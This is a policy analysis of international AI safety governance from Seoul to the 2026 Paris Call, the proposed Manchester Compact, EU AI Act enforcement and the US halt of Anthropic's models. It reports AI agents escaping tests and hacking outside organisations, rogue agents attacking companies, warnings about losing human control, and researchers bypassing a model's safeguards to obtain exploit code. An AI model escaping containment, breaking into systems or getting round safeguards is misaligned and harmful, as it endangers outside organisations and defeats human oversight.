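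In 2025, METR counted twelve of the twenty signatories with published frameworks. The other eight were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Mistral, France's leading developer, therefore missed a deadline that fell at the summit France hosted.

The dates are good evidence that the promise had an effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks between 3 and 10 February 2025, and the Paris summit opened on the 10th. The companies confirmed the link by describing the frameworks as meeting their Seoul commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had acted before Seoul, so the summit could have prompted at most nine companies to write one. Some of those nine would probably have written something similar later, because the EU's AI Act was about to require risk management from developers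 of the largest models.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, gave the twelve frameworks low scores, between 8% and 35%, against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify when the company would pause development. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models, then missed its own deadline for the final version by three months.

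Companies also interpreted their promises loosely. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a full safety report until weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but Britain, which had co-hosted the summit, had no way to penalise the company. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax some requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

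Critics are right that the declarations made at Seoul had no force of their own, and eight companies faced no visible consequences for publishing no safety framework. But the practice of writing these frameworks later entered rules that do have force. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice must write a framework and submit it to the European Commission. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it, and New York passed a similar law. Legislators can more easily require something that companies already do, because companies can't call it impossible. California's legislators noted in their bill that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, and that voluntary reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public.

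The hosts deserve credit for spreading the idea of the frameworks, which Britain took from METR and Anthropic. Britain put the idea in official guidance and, with South Korea, persuaded companies on three continents to adopt it. France supplied the deadline but gave the frameworks little prominence in its own programme. Canada played a smaller part, signing the leaders' declaration in Seoul with other governments.

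The Seoul text worked as well as it did because outsiders could check whether each named company had published the required document by the deadline. The promise to stop development above an intolerable level of risk was much harder to check, since each company chose the level itself.

### Why safety lost its place

The hosts' priorities changed quickly after Seoul.

| Meeting | Host's emphasis | Main result | United States, UK and China |
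|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier AI | Declaration, and a plan for government testing | All three signed the declaration |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Companies promise safety frameworks | US and UK signed the leaders' declaration; China did not |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public benefit, jobs and investment | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | China signed; US and UK did not |
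| Kananaskis, June 2025 (Canada's G7) | Use of AI by business and government | Statement on AI for prosperity | US and UK joined; China is not a member |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and access | Declaration, and company promises on usage data and multilingual tests | All three endorsed the declaration |
| Évian, June 2026 (France's G7) | Safe and rapid deployment | Leaders meet the heads of three frontier developers | US and UK are members; China is not |

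Governments had agreed in Seoul to use the Paris summit to define thresholds for risks serious enough to need an international response. According to TVC News, Paris "went the other way", and Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity. Macron's officials had divided the programme into five themes, and safety was only part of one. The final statement, the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration*, lists 58 countries and 15 organisations, including Inria and the AI company Hugging Face. It covers jobs, consumer protection and the danger of a few companies dominating the market.

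Britain refused to sign, citing the national interest, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer also complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The complaint was fair, because the statement gave developers nothing specific to do. But the United States also refused, for nearly opposite reasons, and Britain's explanation would have been more convincing if the government had published the wording it wanted.

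The move away from safety had several causes. The disasters that some speakers at Bletchley feared had not happened, and France wanted investment for its data centres and customers for Mistral. Donald Trump had returned to office and opposed international rules. The guest lists had also grown to include more countries whose main worry was having no access to AI. An analysis published by eTrade for all announced the end of the "Bletchley AI safety narrative" and compared safety researchers to the fact-checkers whom Meta had just dropped.

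Canada also moved in this direction in June 2025, when its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country would put less weight on warnings and regulation. A week later, Carney hosted the G7 at Kananaskis, where leaders agreed to help small companies and public services use AI. Canada did keep up one safety measure from earlier G7 presidencies, the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began in 2023. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers credited Canada with advancing the framework and noted that many more companies were taking part.

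India chaired the New Delhi summit with development as its main theme. Nearly ninety countries and organisations endorsed the declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. No host had secured the endorsement of all three since Bletchley. Such broad support required a text with few demands. The United States endorsed it even though Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told delegates at the summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI.

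### What brought it back

Safety returned to the agenda within months, mostly because of what new models could do. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and AISI confirmed that it was good at attacking computer networks. On 29 May the G7 digital ministers met in Paris under France's presidency. In their declaration they still promoted innovation, but also recognised that criminals could misuse AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

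Two weeks later G7 leaders had lunch in Évian with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. France chose the theme "a safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI, so it had not given up on growth. SecurityWeek reported that, just before the meeting, a US government directive had forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline. The dispute increased European distrust of American dominance in AI and gave governments that cared little about alignment a reason to want agreed rules on frontier models.

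The accidents in July, in which AI agents being tested attacked outside systems, made loss of control a practical subject for diplomats. The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) linked political concern that autumn to rogue agents that had tried, sometimes successfully, to hack companies and governments.

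In 21 months, Macron went from hosting a summit that neglected safety to asking developers for shutdown mechanisms. He was president throughout, so a change of government can't explain the shift. The shared scientific reports can't explain much of it either, since the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report was available before the 2025 summit. Researchers had described many of these dangers in advance, but governments gave them priority only after seeing them in real systems.

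### What the Paris Call commits anyone to

On 9 November 2026 Macron announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The first signatories, listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. LawZero and SaferAI were among four civil society supporters.

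Google and Meta did not sign Macron's Paris Call, although both had signed at Seoul. China and the United States did not sign it either. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken part in the discussion, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The table lists each promise beside the wording that weakens it.

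| Subject | Promise | Wording that weakens it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework | Signatories will establish one for evaluating models and managing risk | It builds "on existing frameworks" | A drafter, a date and shared risk limits |
| Publishing results | Signatories will publish test findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings; the repository "could encompass" test methods and results | A rule on what counts as sensitive |
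| Disclosure | Developers will disclose abilities, limitations and known risks | None | A recipient and a date |
| Outside tests | Developers will support independent evaluation | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | A right of access and a minimum testing time |
| Shutdown | Developers will build in ways to stop a model, even during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" | The conditions for using them |
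| Incidents | Signatories will share information and give early warnings | They "recognize the value" of better reporting and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" | A time limit and an agreed definition |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels | Only for concerns about "systemic risks" on "reasonable grounds" | A date for opening them |

The promise on outside tests has a second qualification, that evaluation should be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI and Anthropic already let AISI test models, so they can keep the promise without changing anything. A company that gives outsiders no access could argue that this is its existing practice.

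One of the strongest phrases has a similar weakness. It commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, but Canada and Britain have no such standards for frontier models, so developers there have nothing to comply with.

Still, the text goes further than earlier declarations in places. Developers accepted that they should be able to stop a model during training and internal use, which AISI's pre-release tests often miss. They also acknowledged the danger of abliteration, a way of editing an open model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Mistral and Hugging Face both signed that passage, although they depend on open models. Governments recognised the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

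The Paris non-profit CeSIA criticised the Paris Call for lacking enforcement, but its lack of deadlines is a bigger problem. The Seoul commitments were no more legally binding, but they set a deadline of February 2025, so anyone could count the companies that had published a framework by then. A developer could sign the Paris Call and do nothing for three years without missing a deadline. The signatories could fix this without renegotiating the text, for example by setting a date for the repository to open and naming an institute to run it.

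### Whether Britain signed

Britain probably signed the declaration, though not in time for the first announcement. It is missing from the Canadian list but appears, along with Japan and Sierra Leone, on the Dutch government's copy, published on 10 November, which brings the total to nine governments. The Prime Minister of Canada had noted that the declaration was open to new endorsements and that the list was changing, so the simplest explanation is that the three joined within a day. The Dutch list also omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list, so one of the two may contain a mistake.

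British sources don't settle whether the UK signed. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), Burnham joined Macron's call and offered AISI's expertise, but the summary does not mention a signature. Stanciuc and Nichols both still counted six governments on 10 November.

Officials were also still editing the text around the time of the announcement. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that sentence. Three weeks later, Burnham made independent checks one of his principles, but no public record shows who asked for "verification" to be added.

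The British government has not explained its decision. The Paris Call addresses both of Starmer's complaints about the 2025 statement, because it describes practical steps and covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also gives a role to the International Network, which Britain coordinates. Britain had a reason to keep quiet about signing, because the United States stayed out and AISI had regained its access to American models only four weeks earlier.

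That month Britain also signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories, including Japan and India but not Canada or France. If the Dutch list is right, only Britain and Japan signed both declarations. This may help Burnham, who has presented Britain as an honest broker.

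### From AISI's letter to the Manchester Compact

On 29 November AISI's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter about AI systems that help build their successors. They wrote that the prospect of "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". As one example, they cited OpenAI, which valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, also quoted their finding that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

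They introduced their main conclusion, that AI could outpace human control, with the words "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, which leaves open the possibility that some will work.

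The next day, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. He read out the conclusion with its caveat, and AISI published the letter that afternoon at his request. His office's press release gave a firmer warning than his advisers had. It left out the words "highly uncertain" and described a world "approaching a dangerous tipping point".

Burnham told the committee that he wanted the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it:

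- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Openness:** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit:** AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

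Burnham was already seeking a G20 agreement before the letter, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 22 September in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, and he repeated the aim on Macron's call. He had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis the day before the letter's date. AISI's directors gave him a public, technical reason for urgency. At the hearing he also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. A cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, which he believed AI had assisted, gave him another reason for urgency.

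The guardrail on control is the hardest to turn into an obligation, because AISI has just told the Prime Minister that nobody knows how to guarantee control. G20 leaders could endorse the guardrail as an aim without changing anything. A useful version would specify what a developer must do until the problem is solved, such as keeping a person in charge of each training run or stopping when a monitor fails. Openness and independent checks are easier to write as duties, since an outsider can see whether a company reported an incident within a day or admitted an inspector.

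The timetable is slow, given that the warning was about recent months. G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long. He promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this December. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which may produce results sooner than the compact. Ministers will seek international agreement before they introduce dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain will therefore ask other countries to accept principles it has not yet written into its own law.

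No other government appears to have publicly endorsed or rejected the compact in the days after the hearing. On 4 December the Greek news site Enikos published *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("'Coalition of the Willing' for AI", 2026), a summary of Politico's reporting on the obstacles. It listed American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight schedule.

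### Whether the compact needs the United States and China

The G20 normally works by consensus, so one member can block or dilute a text. The United States also holds the presidency until Britain takes over. On 1 September a White House official said the United States would press the other members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Trump has rejected the global rules that Burnham wants (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*).

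The American position leaves some room for agreement. Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same week that he called for global rules at the UN. The San Francisco Declaration shows that American officials will sign texts that protect American technology. Burnham's four guardrails don't require a new international body, and AISI could do some of the technical work of one. The United States may therefore agree more easily to incident reports on cyberattacks, for example, than to foreign inspections of OpenAI.

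China has been more willing to sign general declarations. It endorsed the texts from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and in July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. It has not signed the Paris Call or said publicly what it thinks of the compact. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found that the United States and China moved further apart during this year's meetings. If Britain proposes an institution to win over China, it will probably lose US support. A text containing only principles could attract both countries, as India's did, but a text they can easily sign is likely to require less of their developers.

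The G20 can adopt a declaration without one of its members, as it did in November 2025 when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit. A compact adopted without the United States could still help Canada, Britain and France align their own tests and incident reports, but it would not cover most frontier development unless the companies joined separately.

Companies can sign international commitments without their governments. OpenAI and Anthropic did so with the Paris Call, as Zhipu did in Seoul, where China did not sign the governments' texts. But according to METR's 2025 count, Zhipu had not published the framework it promised, and in September 2026 a single White House request interrupted AISI's access to American models. A company's signature is therefore most useful where its government agrees or is indifferent. The compact could realistically aim for incident reporting and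 published safety frameworks even if the United States stays out, but it is unlikely to secure guaranteed foreign access to unreleased models.

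## What national and European law can require of foreign developers

A company that ignores the Paris Call risks embarrassment, but one that breaks a law can be fined or lose access to a market. Canada, Britain and France can set conditions for selling or using a foreign model within their borders, as they do for imported cars and medicines, although they cannot license a model that a developer trains in California.

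A legislature can place duties on the developer when the model goes on sale in the country, on the bank or hospital that uses it, or on anyone who wants a government contract. How well any of these works depends on how much the company wants the market. OpenAI has customers and staff in London and Paris, so it has something to lose there, while a Chinese laboratory that publishes a model's weights for free may have no customers or staff in either city. A condition on sales also does not cover models that a company uses only internally or sells only to Americans.

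### Canada's lapsed bill

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. AIDA would have applied to companies that developed, supplied or ran AI systems in international or interprovincial trade, so it could have covered an American developer with Canadian customers. A company responsible for a "high-impact" system would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias, publish a plain description of the system, and tell the minister if the system caused material harm. The minister could have ordered a company to stop offering a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines would have run up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue for breaking these rules, and up to C$25 million or 5% for the most serious offences.

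The government wrote the bill before ChatGPT appeared and left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed the kinds of system that would count, such as those used in hiring, and added separate duties for general-purpose systems. Critics objected that the same minister would both promote and regulate the industry. A parliamentary committee was still studying the bill when Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, which ended all unfinished government bills.

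Mark Carney's government has not revived AIDA. It has chosen to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute and keep the September 2023 voluntary code for advanced generative AI, and it has promised new privacy and online safety laws. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it. The same expert did not expect a general AI law, since the government's priority is to commercialise AI.

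### Britain's promised law

Britain's Conservative government decided in 2023 to leave AI to existing regulators, each in its own field. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes this as regulating the use of AI but not its development. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

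Ministers postponed the bill in early 2025, reportedly to stay close to the new US administration. In October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

On 19 October ministers tried a less direct route, tabling an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said the amendment was meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026) read it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article that criticised the lack of scrutiny. Smith argued that if a power company or data centre relied on a model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. It could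 then inspect the developer, make it test the model and impose sanctions, wherever the developer had its headquarters. On that reading, ministers were seeking part of a frontier AI law through a cybersecurity bill. If Parliament approved the amendment, they still planned to consult industry and write further regulations.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of MPs from three parties, listed ten gaps in British law. These included the lack of any legal power to see a model or stop a release, and of any duty to report incidents. The MPs also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. They recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower rules for known risks.

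The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December. He argued that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed one, and that compulsory testing before release would be counter-productive (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

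Byrne is right that Britain has the power to regulate foreign developers. South Korea, which also has no frontier developer, passed a law with duties for general-purpose AI in 2025. Reynolds's stronger point is that using this power might harm a medium-sized market. For now, Britain has no frontier AI law, and the minister responsible for business opposes one.

### France and the AI Act

France is subject to the strictest rules of the three countries, and it tried to weaken them. In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper against binding rules for the large models that other products run on. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. French officials feared that the rules would hold back Mistral, which Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising. Negotiators agreed on binding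 duties that December. Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced, but France voted for the Act in February 2024.

All developers of general-purpose models must give regulators and business customers technical information, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Free open models escape some of the paperwork. Models that carry systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations of training compute, bring four more duties:

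- **Evaluation:** The developer tests the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- **Risk reduction:** It assesses and reduces risks that could spread across the EU.
- **Incident reports:** It tells the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, about serious incidents "without undue delay".
- **Security:** It protects the model and the computers that hold it.

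The duties apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. They probably apply to Mistral's Large 4 too.

France still got part of what it wanted, because the Act leaves much of the detail to the voluntary code of practice of 2025. Developers can point to the code to show that they comply with the Act, but Schwab and colleagues noted that following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. An amending law in 2026 also removed the Commission's power to make such a code apply to everyone, so the most detailed safety rules in Europe bind only the companies that sign them.

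Only the Commission can enforce these duties against the developer of a general-purpose model, though national authorities supervise many AI products. A French authority that suspects OpenAI of a breach can ask the Commission to use its powers.

### The first use of the Commission's powers

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require changes, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

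The Commission's first cases came from the summer's accidents. An OpenAI agent had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both developers handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. These requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

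No formal investigation had opened by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

The cases could show how much of a developer's work the Act covers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents. The counterargument is that the escapes could show that the companies failed to assess risks properly. The exemption would also be harder to claim for a model already on sale. If the lawyers are right, European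 regulators can act on unsafe models once they are on the market but have little say over how safely developers build and test them before then.

### How twenty jurisdictions compare

Canada and Britain are typical in having few binding rules for developers. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the EU for provisions on assessing systemic risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

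The researchers included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it addressed risks specific to such models. They usually made one record for each relevant section, noting who had to act, how firmly the text was worded and whether the document was law. A firmly worded document may not be law, since guidance can list things a company "must" do without giving anyone the power to enforce them. The researchers also recorded when a full search found nothing on a subject. An AI model proposed about 80% of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

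One study found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 (22%) were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of those. Of the 136 provisions on testing, only six (4%) were binding.

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on how many of the six require a developer to test its model. They report no such duty outside the EU in their abstract, but count Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 law as one in their detailed results. It is safer to conclude that at most two of the twenty jurisdictions have such a duty. Korea's law covers fewer models than the EU's because its compute threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and a model must meet two further conditions.

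| | Canada | United Kingdom | France's own rules | EU rules, which apply in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding provisions** | A few | 12 | None | 26 |
| **Binding duty on developers to test models** | None | None | None | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| **Serious incident reports** | No duty | Guidance asks firms to have procedures | No duty | Binding duty on developers |
| **Who tests models** | Government institute, by agreement | AISI, by agreement | INESIA's members | Developers; the AI Office can also evaluate |

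The number of provisions a country has can be a misleading measure of what it requires of developers. Britain had 44 provisions in sixteen documents, one of the highest totals in the study, but only twelve were binding. Those twelve came from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none placed a duty on developers of general-purpose models. France and Germany together had only fifteen provisions outside EU law, yet developers selling there face much stricter duties than in Britain.

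The study left out defence and national security rules, which matter here because AISI works with the intelligence agencies and France's defence secretariat helps run INESIA. It also recorded what documents require but not whether anyone complies. A Japanese interviewee said that companies in Japan treat a ministry's guidance as an order, so some of the 78% of provisions outside binding law may be more effective than they appear. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they based their categories partly on the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them so fully. This doesn't affect the basic finding that few laws require developers to test anything.

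### Why testers can seldom compel

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's could act on its findings. This is partly because a laboratory is easier to create than a regulator. A minister can hire engineers within an existing department, as Britain did in 2023, but the power to enter a company's premises or block a product requires an Act of Parliament, with penalties and a right of appeal.

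The bodies that already have such powers know less about models. Four in five of the 144 public bodies in the study existed before they took on AI. A financial regulator can punish a bank for using AI carelessly, but it probably couldn't run a cyber range. Its powers also depend on the harm it was set up to prevent. If a model fails without causing a data breach, a service failure or a suspicious payment, there may be no existing duty to report it.

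Schwab and colleagues found that testing rules usually name a type of test without saying which result would count as failure. When AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack in six of ten attempts, no British rule determined whether that was too many. A power to stop a release would be hard to use fairly without a pass mark, because the company could reasonably ask which standard it had broken.

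A national parliament can close these gaps. Britain would not need American or Chinese agreement to decide who must receive AISI's findings and what the recipient may do with them.

### Whether to make AISI's access a legal duty

A legal duty to let AISI test models would cover companies that have no agreement with it, and could guarantee testers a minimum amount of time. It would also protect AISI's access if a developer's management or commercial strategy changed.

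The main objection, raised by Reynolds, is that developers might keep their models out of Britain. Smith cites a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%, perhaps data protection rules or the order in which companies enter markets. The extra four percentage points in the EU give a rough estimate of the effect of stricter regulation, though the AI Act is only one of several European laws that could cause delays. These figures suggest that a law would delay some releases but would not cut off Britain's access to models. But the British economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's, so developers might be less willing to accept strict rules there.

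Constantin, citing *The Guardian*, reports a narrower worry among officials that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models. The White House's request in September makes this plausible. A British law could not have forced the Americans to give way, and might not even have applied. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations, so a duty triggered by a sale in Britain would have had no effect in the case that most alarmed AISI's supporters.

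European law also gives no public body a routine right to test every model before release. Developers must test their own models, and the AI Office can examine a model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. AISI gets more early access through developers' consent than the Commission can legally require.

Britain would therefore gain most by starting with duties that don't depend on early access. A developer could avoid a compulsory test by launching in Britain a month late, but it would still have to report an incident if one of its agents broke into a British hospital. The same law could let a regulator demand information about a model already on sale and restrict the model if AISI found a grave danger. Testing before release could stay voluntary, and the law could include a reserve power to require it of developers that offer a model widely in Britain but refuse to cooperate.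 AISI would still have no guaranteed access to the newest models, but a British statute probably can't provide that while the American government controls when foreigners see them.

### Whether European rules spread

Canada and Britain might benefit from the AI Act without passing a similar law, through the Brussels effect. This is the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide because separate products for Europe would cost too much. Many companies responded to the EU's data protection law by rebuilding their systems for storing data and recording consent, and then had little reason to run a weaker version elsewhere.

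Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on whether this will happen with AI. J. Christoph, writing in *AI Policy Bulletin* in 2026, argued that it mostly won't, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, which costs little compared with building the model. Christoph made an exception for frontier models, if the EU demanded changes to the model itself early enough. M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African research group, argued in 2025 that the EU's code of practice already does this. Its safety measures apply to the model, so a company that signs would find it costly to make a different version for each market.

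Both views depend on whether keeping a separate version for Europe costs a company more than following the European rule everywhere. If it does, the company will apply the rule worldwide. Which option costs more varies by duty.

| Duty | Can a company limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Documents for regulators and customers | Yes, at little cost |
| Filters and monitoring of users | Usually, because they work outside the model |
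| Testing before release | Hardly, because one test covers the same model everywhere |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Hardly, if every market uses the same weights |
| Changing how the model learns | Only by training or adapting a second version |

Developers already switch filters off for AISI's hacking tests, so they could also use stricter filters in France than in Canada. Christoph's argument is therefore strong for paperwork and many safeguards, and Iradukunda's is stronger for testing, security and training.

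Both arguments neglect that companies can also choose to keep their models out of the EU. Meta refused to sign the code of practice in 2025, and its licence for the Llama 4 models did not allow people living in the EU or companies based there to run or adapt the models. When a developer does this, the European rule does not protect people elsewhere.

Other governments could spread the rules by copying them, but few have. Schwab and colleagues found that countries other than Korea borrowed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, but not its category of general-purpose models. A Chilean bill modelled on the Act has stalled. Switzerland relies on the Act's effect on companies that also sell in the EU, according to an expert who reviewed its entry, but it cannot enforce the Act's duties itself.

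There is also little evidence from developers that European law has changed what they do outside Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and publish safety frameworks that apply beyond Europe, but all three had frameworks before the code existed, and California now requires them too. No frontier developer appears to have announced that it changed a model for all its users because of the AI Act.

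The Commission's two cases could provide better evidence. If the Commission made OpenAI and Anthropic contain their test agents more securely, the companies would have to do so in their own laboratories, and people in Canada and Britain would be safer too. But the research exemption may prevent the Commission from regulating containment during testing.

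## Whether pressure from outside can change frontier development

Canada, Britain and France can set terms for selling foreign models in their own markets, but they have a harder time influencing how developers build them. Governments, researchers and campaigners disagree about whether middle powers can influence development, and about what they lose by trying. Most frontier developers are based in the United States, whose government showed in one evening in June 2026 that a host state can have a large effect on them.

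### The halt to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations that look for flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to cut off every foreign national, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

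The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

Commerce used export law, which normally covers goods such as chips. Its letter imposed an "is informed" requirement, a way to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis uncertain. Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. It also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology.

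It is also unclear whether a company exports a model by letting a foreigner use it over the internet. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights. Commerce's export bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the point.

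The US Commerce Department had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The halt ended in stages. On 26 June, the US Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in its talks with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. At first, only American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

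By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company had also promised US officials earlier access to its strongest models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. A host state had changed a frontier developer's safeguards and testing arrangements in under three weeks. The filter may not have made anyone much safer, since weaker models could already do what it blocks.

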